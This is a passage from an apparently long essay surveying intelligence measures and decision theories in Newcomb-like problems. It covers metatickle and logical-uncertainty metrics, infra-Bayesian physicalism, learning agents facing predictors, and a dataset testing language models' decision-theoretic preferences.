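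The one-boxer's T* falls in the second row, where its estimate is far higher than the two-boxer's, so the one-boxer qualifies. The two-boxer's T* falls in the third row, the only one where its gain is positive. The contents are fixed there and taking both boxes adds $1,000, so the two-boxer also qualifies. On this reading, the condition does not distinguish between them. If the predictor instead simulates the programmer in full, the forecast takes as long to calculate as the program, so the third row disappears and only the one-boxer clearly qualifies.

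The idle program from the earlier example can also qualify. If the wealth of a universe takes a while to calculate, then at some time limit, learning that the program is idle raises the estimate from about 100,800 to 500,000. At that limit, the estimate for the useful program is only about 13,200.

The author had no proof that any program meets the condition, and no settled way to grade programs that don't. Comparing the gains of different programs didn't seem sensible, so the proposal tests only whether a program is the best and doesn't score the others.

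It also does not resolve two difficulties that the author had raised with Legg and Hutter's measure. First, for some utility functions, a very simple program that learns nothing would do best, and it seems odd to call it intelligent. Second, simulating randomly generated universes can take enormous computing power, although limited resources were enough for natural selection to favor intelligence.

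### Assuming that something selected the program

In April 2013 the author tried a different measure, which *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* relates to the "metatickle" version of EDT. Knowledge of the process that produced the program has the same role in this measure as the smoker's desire has in the tickle defense.

A programmer who builds an idle robot shouldn't conclude that she lives in a rich universe, because she knows that her own work made it idle. The evidential score doesn't account for this when the rough model D doesn't describe her. Putting a person into D would be impractical, so the author added a generic process that tends to produce intelligent programs, with a number β for the strength of that tendency.

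The definition has two parts:

1. Universes that tend to produce programs with high scores get extra weight, and a larger β makes this adjustment stronger.
2. The score of Q is its expected utility under the adjusted weights: I(Q) = E_β,I(U | the program at t is Q).

The scores and the weights determine each other. Any set of scores that satisfies the equation is a solution. The author hoped that a fixed-point theorem would show when a solution exists and whether it is unique, but hadn't proved either.

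The metatickle measure favors two-boxing if the predictor models the selection process before t. Suppose the process occasionally produces an unusual program by a fluke that nobody can foresee. The forecast then depends on the process, and the particular program that comes out is no further evidence about it. If f is the probability that the opaque box is full, the scores are

- one-boxer: 1,000,000f
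- two-boxer: 1,000,000f + 1,000

A strong process will therefore nearly always produce two-boxers. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so f is close to zero and the two-boxer usually gets $1,000. If the process nearly always produced one-boxers, the box would be full, but an occasional two-boxer would then score $1,001,000, so a process that selects for high scores couldn't keep favoring one-boxers.

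If the predictor reads the finished program after t and then fills the box, the one-boxer scores higher, as it does under the causal measure.

### Whether the metatickle verdict is sensible

The author defended two-boxing even when the predictor models the process. A program that takes one box would be a fluke, so the predictor wouldn't have foreseen it and the box would still be empty. The process is also doing its job, because its purpose is to maximize intelligence, not utility. The author compared the case to a predictor who gives utility only if the program is made unintelligent, and argued that nobody would find it paradoxical there that maximizing intelligence fails to maximize utility.

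The point about flukes is correct for a predictor who can't foresee them. But the predictor in the earlier example was right 99% of the time whichever program the programmer was going to write, so an unusual one-boxer probably finds a full box.

| What the predictor can foresee | Metatickle score, one-boxer | Metatickle score, two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| What the process usually produces | about 0 | about 1,000 |
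| Which program the programmer will write, flukes included | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| What the finished program will do | 990,000 | 11,000 |

The metatickle measure doesn't always favor taking both boxes when the prediction comes before t. Which choice it favors depends on whether the predictor can detect anything about the program that we can't infer from the process.

The contrast between intelligence and utility is less convincing, because the score is an expected utility. The process picks the program with the highest expected utility, given that this process is the one being used. If a different process aimed to produce one-boxers, the predictor would fill the box and each program would receive a million. Someone choosing a process before the predictor has looked should prefer that one, even by causal reasoning. The author's defense can justify ranking the two-boxer higher within a given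 process, but it doesn't show that designers should adopt the measure as their standard.

The author also rejected the critics' usual reply that the predictor reacts only to a choice, arguing that from the standpoint of the process the program is the final choice. This seems to help the critics, since the predictor would then be reacting to a choice.

Outside Newcomb's problem, the metatickle measure improves on both earlier scores. It lets a robot treat its own joint-sealing routine as evidence that its planet is wet, which the causal score prevented. As β grows, universes that produce programs for irrelevant reasons also lose weight, so an idle program should lose its undeserved credit. The author suspected that this credit would probably disappear in the limit, but did not prove that the scores converge.

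### Reasoning that stops short of the answer

By February 2014 the author had returned to UDT with a measure that does give every program a score. The measure relies on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but one hasn't worked out, such as a distant digit of π.

*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* assigns probabilities to the statements of a formal system, such as a set of axioms for arithmetic, in this way:

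1. Toss a fair coin for each statement to decide whether to call it true or false.
2. Look for contradictions whose proofs have a length of at most d.
3. If there are any, toss all the coins again.

The probability of a statement s at depth d is then

P_d(s) = P₀(s | there are no contradictions of length ≤ d)

where P₀ gives every statement a probability of ½. A statement with a short proof has a probability of 1, and one with a short disproof has a probability of 0. A statement longer than d keeps its ½. The author realized while writing that a forum member called Benja had already proposed essentially the same method.

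This lets one suppose something false without the absurd results that worried Schwarz. If a procedure in fact outputs "two boxes", that output has not been derived at a shallow enough depth, so "one box" still has a positive probability and one can ask what utility it would lead to.

The score of a program Q₀ is

I(Q₀) = E_H[E_max(U | "H produces Q₀")]

H is a hypothesis about the universe and is also a program. The outer average covers all hypotheses, whether or not they really produce Q₀. The inner term is the expected utility in H, supposing that H produces Q₀. "Max" means that the reasoning goes as deep as it can without refuting that supposition.

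Each hypothesis gets the weight

2^(−L) × (1 − e^(−h/τ))

Here L is the length of H in bits, h is how long H obeys the rough model D, and τ is a constant that sets how far to trust D. A commenter worried that a very short hypothesis could dominate even if it violated D after a single step. The author answered that a large τ suppresses such hypotheses. If τ is a million, the second factor for h = 1 is about one in a million, which cancels a length advantage of about 20 bits.

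### Why the one-boxer scores higher

The post's one remark on Newcomb's problem is that it is easy to prove how much money follows from a given choice, but very hard to prove which choice the agent will make. Over a range of depths, therefore, both choices still look possible and the payoff of each is known.

To put figures on this, suppose that in 99% of hypotheses, by weight, the predictor runs the same calculation that determines which program the programmer writes. In the other 1%, a fault reverses the predictor's answer. Then the scores are

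- one-boxer: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxer: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

(The formula requires utilities between 0 and 1, so these dollar figures would need rescaling.)

These scores equal the evidential scores, but the logical measure treats the idle program differently. It averages over all the hypotheses, so one universe in ten is rich whichever program we suppose was written. If a short calculation shows how rich each universe is, supposing that its programmer wrote the idle program doesn't change its wealth.

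| Measure | One-boxer | Two-boxer | Idle program | Useful program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 990,000 | 11,000 | 500,000 | about 13,200 |
| Causal | 500,000 | 501,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Logical uncertainty | 990,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Critics of the causal measure want this combination, but it depends on which facts take longest to prove. If the predictor uses a shortcut, reasoning can establish the forecast before it establishes the program. The deepest permitted reasoning then already settles what is in the box, and the scores return to 500,000 for the one-boxer and 501,000 for the two-boxer, even though the predictor is just as accurate. If the wealth of a universe is hard to calculate but its connection with idle programs is easy to prove, the idle program can regain its undeserved credit.

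FDT's verdict also depends on how the predictor works. The logical measure replaces the question of what counts as a model of the agent with one about the lengths of proofs. The new question is more precise, but it's not obvious that the length of a proof should decide whether an agent is intelligent.

### The commenters' doubts

One commenter interpreted the depth limit as an attempt to solve the "5-and-10 problem", in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10. If the agent can prove that it will take the $5, it can also prove that taking the $10 would earn nothing, because anything follows from a falsehood. The second proof may be why it takes the $5. Stopping the reasoning earlier avoids this, though the commenter suspected it might create other problems.

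Much of the discussion was about whether P_d(s) converges as d grows if the axioms neither prove nor disprove s, which the post left open. A commenter argued that it doesn't, using the example of a statement X, an unrelated statement Y, and "Y implies X". Assigning truth values to these three by coin toss gives eight combinations. One is contradictory because Y and "Y implies X" are true while X is false. X is true in four of the remaining seven, so its probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.57. The commenter thought the probability would keep changing because there are endless new statements to use as Y.

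The author replied by considering a symbol X that no axiom constrains. Every consistent assignment in which X is true has a matching one in which X is false. Contradictions that push the probability of X up therefore have counterparts that push it down, so it should stay near ½. This answers the argument for that kind of statement but doesn't prove that the probabilities converge in general. Another commenter suggested settling the statements one at a time and revising earlier answers whenever a contradiction appears, which would make the probabilities converge by design.

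The author argued that convergence isn't a problem for the measure itself as long as the utility function is computable, since enough reasoning then determines every digit of the utility. The payoffs in Newcomb's problem are simple sums of money, so the doubts about undecidable statements don't affect the verdict.

The measure also doesn't solve a problem of self-trust, as its author accepted. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own soundness, so an agent that reasons within the system may be unable to rely on all of its own conclusions. Unlike AIXI, the program with the highest score has no simple description, because under this measure a program's calculations take time and can have side effects.

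### An ideal universe and a physical one

A follow-up in March 2014 considered what happens when an agent discovers that D is wrong. Suppose D describes the agent as a brain made of elementary particles, and the agent learns that it is a computer simulation accurate only to the level of molecules. Under the earlier measure, it would lose its grounds for trusting its own reasoning.

The new version used two universes. In an "ideal" universe X, the agent's hardware always works as designed. Utility depends on a separate physical universe Y, where the hardware can break. The score of a program q is

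I(q) = E_X[E_Y(E_L(U(Y) | the program in X is q)) | X obeys the hardware's rules]

E_L is an expectation under logical uncertainty. Nothing passes between X and Y, so supposing that q is the program in X affects this expectation only through its logical consequences for programs in Y. The measure doesn't adjust the prior over Y to fit the agent's hardware, which brings it closer to updateless decision theory (UDT).

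The author then found that a bad prior could still produce silly scores. If the prior strongly favored universes whose inhabitants reward robots whose code is all zeros and destroy all other robots, that code would count as the most intelligent. A further version therefore scored a "child" program that only observes the world and writes a program for an "adult" machine. The score depends on the program the child writes and ignores side effects of the child's own code.

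A commenter asked to see the calculation for a simple device such as a thermostat. The author replied that this would be very hard to do literally, because the formula involves uncomputable probabilities, but that a simplified version might be possible. Without such a calculation, the multiverse measure's result for Newcomb's problem still depends on the unproved assumption that supposing a different program also changes the forecast.

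### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Infra-Bayesianism, a later framework for agents inside their universes that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, lets an agent consider a range of probabilities where it has no good reason to choose one. AXRP (2021) presents the framework as a way to deal with environments that can simulate an agent's future choices and reward or punish the agent in advance, as Newcomb's predictor does.

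*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, applies infra-Bayesianism to naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about a universe that contains it. In the paper, hypotheses cover both physical states and the results of computations. A mathematical operation, the bridge transform, then determines, roughly, which computations a universe runs. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) also discusses naturalized induction.

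Ordinary probabilities don't work here because a result you already know can't tell you which universes calculate it. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 holds in every universe, whether or not anything there calculates it. The agent therefore needs to leave the results of some computations open, including its own future choices. The 2014 measure left the agent's program open by limiting the depth of reasoning, while infra-Bayesian physicalism leaves results open by not assigning each one a single probability.

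This could help with Newcomb's problem. If a predictor runs the agent's program, the same computation occurs in two places, and a theory based on counterfactuals about the computation's result can change both. A score built on this idea would presumably favor one-boxing against such a predictor. It is less clear whether it would still do so if the predictor used a shortcut instead of running the program. The bridge transform identifies computations, but it doesn't by itself establish that a one-boxing program scores higher when the forecast is made before the program exists.

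Kosoy and Appel give proofs for their mathematical framework, but a review attached to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year later reported little progress on the framework's open problems. The review's strongest objection was to the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never makes things worse by the agent's standards. Most people's preferences conflict with this, since they would rather that a computation amounting to someone's suffering didn't run. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes new definitions that remove the requirement.

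## How learning agents fare when the environment predicts them

Nobody can calculate the intelligence measures described so far exactly, because they average over infinitely many possible worlds. But a programmer can write a simple learning program without choosing a decision theory for it in advance, have it face a predictor thousands of times, and see which boxes it ends up taking. What the program learns depends on what the predictor forecasts and on whether the program estimates the value of single acts or whole policies.

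### Planning several steps ahead

Most discussions of Newcomb's problem concern a single choice, but a learning agent acts many times and observes something after each act. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter work out what CDT and EDT recommend to such an agent when it is part of the world it acts in. This world has a hidden state that can influence both the agent's acts and its observations. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. The agent's model of the world, μ, gives probabilities for its own future acts as well as for its observations.

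To value an act, the agent considers each observation that might come next. It adds the utility of that observation to the value of what it expects to happen afterwards, and weights the total by the observation's probability. There are three ways to calculate that probability:

- action-evidential: μ(observation | history, this act)
- policy-evidential: μ(observation | history, this act, the later acts in the agent's plan)
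- causal: μ(observation | history, do(this act))

EDT therefore has two extensions to sequences of acts, while CDT has only one, because setting the later acts from outside gives no evidence about the hidden state, so including them changes nothing. All three versions treat acts the agent has already performed as evidence.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. A causal agent is indifferent to looking, but both evidential agents prefer not to, like the evidential reasoner who pays to keep the contents hidden.

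Suppose that the agent's model makes a full and an empty box equally likely at first, that looking is no evidence about the contents, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time about the final choice. The values are then:

| | Look, then take both | Don't look, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | $501,000 | $990,000 |
| Policy-evidential | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Causal | $501,000 | $501,000 |

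The action-evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes after looking, but unlike the policy-evidential agent, it doesn't yet count this as evidence that the box is empty. If keeping the box closed costs $600,000, the policy-evidential agent pays, because it expects $390,000 if it pays and $11,000 if it looks. The action-evidential agent expects $501,000 from looking, so it looks, and it will probably find the box empty.

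Counting later acts as evidence can also lead to a bad choice. Everitt and colleagues replace the smoking lesion with a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. In their sequential version, the agent can first see a doctor, who tests for the parasite and removes it. Seeing the doctor lowers utility by 4, having the parasite lowers it by 10, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. If the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of having the parasite, it should see the doctor, since it would otherwise lose 5 on average. The action-evidential agent does so. But the policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one as evidence that it is healthy, so it stays at home and forgoes the worthwhile treatment.

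### When an exploratory choice finds the box full

Those agents start with an accurate model of the predictor. Reinforcement learning is for agents that have no such model and must learn from rewards. Many of these agents are value-based, meaning they keep an estimate of each act's reward and usually choose the act with the highest estimate. They occasionally try another act in case its estimate is wrong.

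In standard reinforcement learning theory, the reward depends on the situation and the act. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) let the reward also depend on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each act. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on randomly chosen days and other drivers can't tell which, careful driving may look like the better choice. But if everyone knows that this type of car always drives carefully, other drivers may cut in front of it and make its journeys longer.

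In one version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds 5 units and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy, and if the agent takes only the opaque box with probability x, the predictor fills that box with probability x. One-boxing then earns 10x on average, and two-boxing earns 10x + 5.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Agent's overall average |
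|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is always to take one box, but an agent that starts close to this policy will move away from it:

1. The agent takes one box 90% of the time and tries both boxes in the other rounds.
2. The predictor knows these probabilities but not which choice will come up in a given round. The opaque box is therefore full 90% of the time, even in rounds when the agent takes both.
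3. The agent finds that one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 14, so it starts taking both boxes more often.
4. The predictor fills the box less often. Both averages fall, but two-boxing still earns 5 more.
5. The agent ends up taking both boxes almost every time and earning about 5 a round.

Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a value-based learner converges to must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable here if every act it uses earns the highest expected reward *given that the agent follows that policy*. If another act earned more, the agent would discover this by exploring and change its behavior. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

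The proof assumes that the agent eventually almost always chooses the act with the highest estimated reward, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Common learning methods satisfy the second assumption if the agent keeps trying every act, uses suitable learning rates, and faces rewards that change smoothly with its policy. An agent that stops exploring too soon could keep taking one box, because it might never learn that two-boxing earns more.

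This looks like a learner discovering CDT for itself, because its exploratory choices work like the randomized trial that MacDermott and colleagues describe, in which the predictor can't foresee who will take both boxes. But the result doesn't clearly favor CDT over EDT. Once the agent's probabilities are fixed, its choice in a particular round is no evidence about what the box contains, so EDT would also recommend taking both. Neal also requires the predictor to be equally accurate about both kinds of chooser, and this one isn't. When x is 90%, the box's contents match the agent's choice in 90% of the rounds in which it takes one box but only 10% of those in which it takes both.

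If the predictor instead predicts each choice with 99% accuracy, including random ones, one-boxing earns 9.9 on average and two-boxing earns 5.1. This is an ordinary learning problem, and a value-based learner should learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code can work out the probabilities of its choices even if it chooses pseudo-randomly.

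In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, and this is also the best policy. An agent that picks whichever city currently looks better, except when it occasionally explores, can't reach this policy because it never gives the two cities equal probability.

Another common kind of learner chooses acts with higher estimated value more often and gradually strengthens this preference. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version in which meeting Death is less bad in Aleppo than in Damascus. The best policy there is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it if its preference strengthened slowly enough.

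In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent, the simulated learners kept switching between moves without settling. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners would never settle, but haven't proved it.

Agents can avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues report that in earlier studies, learners of this kind converged to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they considered. In the table above, such an agent would compare the overall averages in the last column and so choose always to take one box.

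### Environments that run a copy of the agent

Alexander and colleagues, whose extended environments can run the agent's own program, get the opposite result from ordinary learners. In an October 2021 version of their paper, they program a repeated Newcomb problem like this:

1. The environment creates a copy of the agent.
2. Before each round, it checks which choice the copy would make. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the copy would take one box, and nothing if the copy would take both.
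3. The real agent chooses and receives its money.
4. The agent and its copy both learn from the result, so they stay alike.

An agent earns $1,000,000 a round if it always takes one box and $1,000 if it always takes both. According to Alexander and colleagues, standard learning agents quickly learn that taking one box is better, even without any knowledge of how the environment works.

The difference from Bell and colleagues' result probably comes from how the agents randomize. Alexander and colleagues recommend agents whose copies behave identically after identical training. Such an agent can still make random choices if it and its copy read the same list of random numbers. When it tries taking both boxes, the copy does too, so the opaque box is empty.

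| What the predictor foresees | What an exploratory two-boxer usually finds | What a value-based learner comes to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's probabilities | A full box, if the agent usually takes one | Take both boxes, if it settles down |
| Each choice, including random ones | An empty box | Take one box |

An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), also tested basic learning agents on a version of Newcomb's problem. It reports that they learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility, and concludes that what such agents learn depends most on what the experimenter rewards and how.

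None of these experiments reproduces the original problem, in which the participant plays once and is told about the predictor. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have solved the original problem. A learner that has lost money by taking both boxes hundreds of times has ordinary evidence about what follows each choice. A defender of CDT can say that the learner has picked up a profitable habit without any view about what its choice causes.

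### Average performance as a measure of self-reflection

Alexander and colleagues use extended environments to define a measure of self-reflection. It uses the Legg-Hutter formula, but adds up rewards over extended environments as well as ordinary ones and requires the agent's total reward in each environment to lie between −1 and 1. The argument for calling this self-reflection is that an agent can't do well on average unless it considers what it *would* do in other situations, because the rewards often depend on that.

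Nobody can calculate this score exactly either. The 2021 version estimates it by running agents in 25 simple environments, all weighted equally. It also runs them in the opposite of each environment, where rewards and penalties are swapped, so that an agent that ignores its environment can't score well by luck.

In one environment, Tempting Button, the agent moves from room to room, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button. If there is a button, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. If there isn't, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment checks what the agent would have done with a button there, and gives it −1 if it would have pushed the button and +1 if it wouldn't have.

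An agent that pushes every button earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 a turn on average, while one that never pushes earns +0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners for 100,000 steps and repeated the test five times:

| Agent | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Q-learner | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |
| Never pushes (calculated) | +0.5 |

All four lost points, and A2C did almost as badly as an agent that pushes every button. The environment resembles the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an agent does best if it is disposed to leave a visible $1,000 behind. Whenever a learner sees a button, pushing it earns 2 points more than not pushing. The penalties for being disposed to push come in other rooms, where the learner's actions have no effect. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the penalty for taking both boxes comes in the same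 round, which makes it much easier to learn.

Alexander and colleagues also test a modification they call a reality check. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have performed all the acts in its history. If not, it treats the history as impossible and repeats one fixed act from then on. In real play, the modified agent behaves exactly like the original. It behaves differently only in impossible histories, which an extended environment can simulate.

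An experiment tested the reality check with two agents, DQN and PPO, on a task that combined balancing a pole on a cart with an extra demand. In one version, the agent lost points unless it acted as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. In the other, it had to act as it would have if it learned half as fast. The reality check improved both agents' results in both versions, over 10,000 attempts at balancing the pole and ten repetitions of the experiment.

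The modified agent checks its own history, which is a kind of self-reflection, but it may score higher on the measure mainly because it becomes easier to predict. It would also do worse in environments that punish agents for freezing in impossible situations. Alexander and colleagues consider such environments contrived and expect them to have little weight under a natural choice of reference machine. They admit that nobody knows what makes a reference machine natural, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether the reality check makes an agent more self-reflective.

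### Infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent based on the infra-Bayesian framework. When the agent considers a range of probabilities, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

In their Newcomb task, the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses from a list of policies, each with a different probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

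p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

If an agent one-boxes with probability p, a perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p, as in Bell and colleagues' version. A predictor that is 50% accurate ignores the policy and guesses. The expected reward is ten times the probability of a one-boxing forecast, plus 1 − p for the visible dollar.

| Accuracy α | Always take one box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
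| 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 55% | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 90% | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $1.00 |

One-boxing is best when the predictor is more than 55% accurate, and two-boxing is best below that. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the infra-Bayesian agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the expected amount. A value-based learner facing the perfect predictor would tend to take both boxes, because it would compare acts under its current policy. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by comparing policies.

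The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers give the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. As Aryal and colleagues say, it has nothing to learn. It doesn't seem to need worst-case reasoning either, since it already knows how the environment works. Any program that calculated each policy's expected reward from the same information would make the same choices.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms classical decision theories on the Newcomb task, but they didn't run any rival agent on it. They argue that a causal agent would take both boxes and earn less. They accept that an evidential agent would also take one box, but argue that it would do so for the wrong reason and could go wrong in similar cases. This may be right, but the Newcomb task can't show it, because their agent and the evidential agent would make the same choice.

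Aryal and colleagues did run other agents in tests without a predictor. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines, and in risky worlds the machine with the better odds could also cause a loss of 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent treated it as unknown whether its world was risky, while a Bayesian agent instead started with a probability that it was. They measured regret, which is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible.

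| Worlds that were risky | Bayesian agent's starting estimate | Median regret, infra-Bayesian | Median regret, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian figures are for an agent that always chose the machine it currently thought best. Caution helped greatly when the Bayesian agent's starting estimate was badly wrong, but it hurt performance when the world was nearly always safe. These tests support the claim about worst-case performance in the paper's title, but they are not evidence for or against taking one box.

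The program handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes, a small set of hypotheses and no state that changes over time. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step problems for future work. A harder test would require the agent to discover the predictor's accuracy, or even that a predictor exists, from its own winnings.

### Language models

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) tests how language models reason about these problems, without making them face a predictor. Some questions have an answer that all decision theorists accept, such as which choice CDT recommends in a given case. Others ask what the model itself would choose where the theories disagree. The models' preferences varied considerably, and models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favor EDT more. Newer models have since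 replaced the ones tested, so this finding is about models of that time. It also doesn't show that EDT is correct, because a model could learn both its skill and its preference from its training text.
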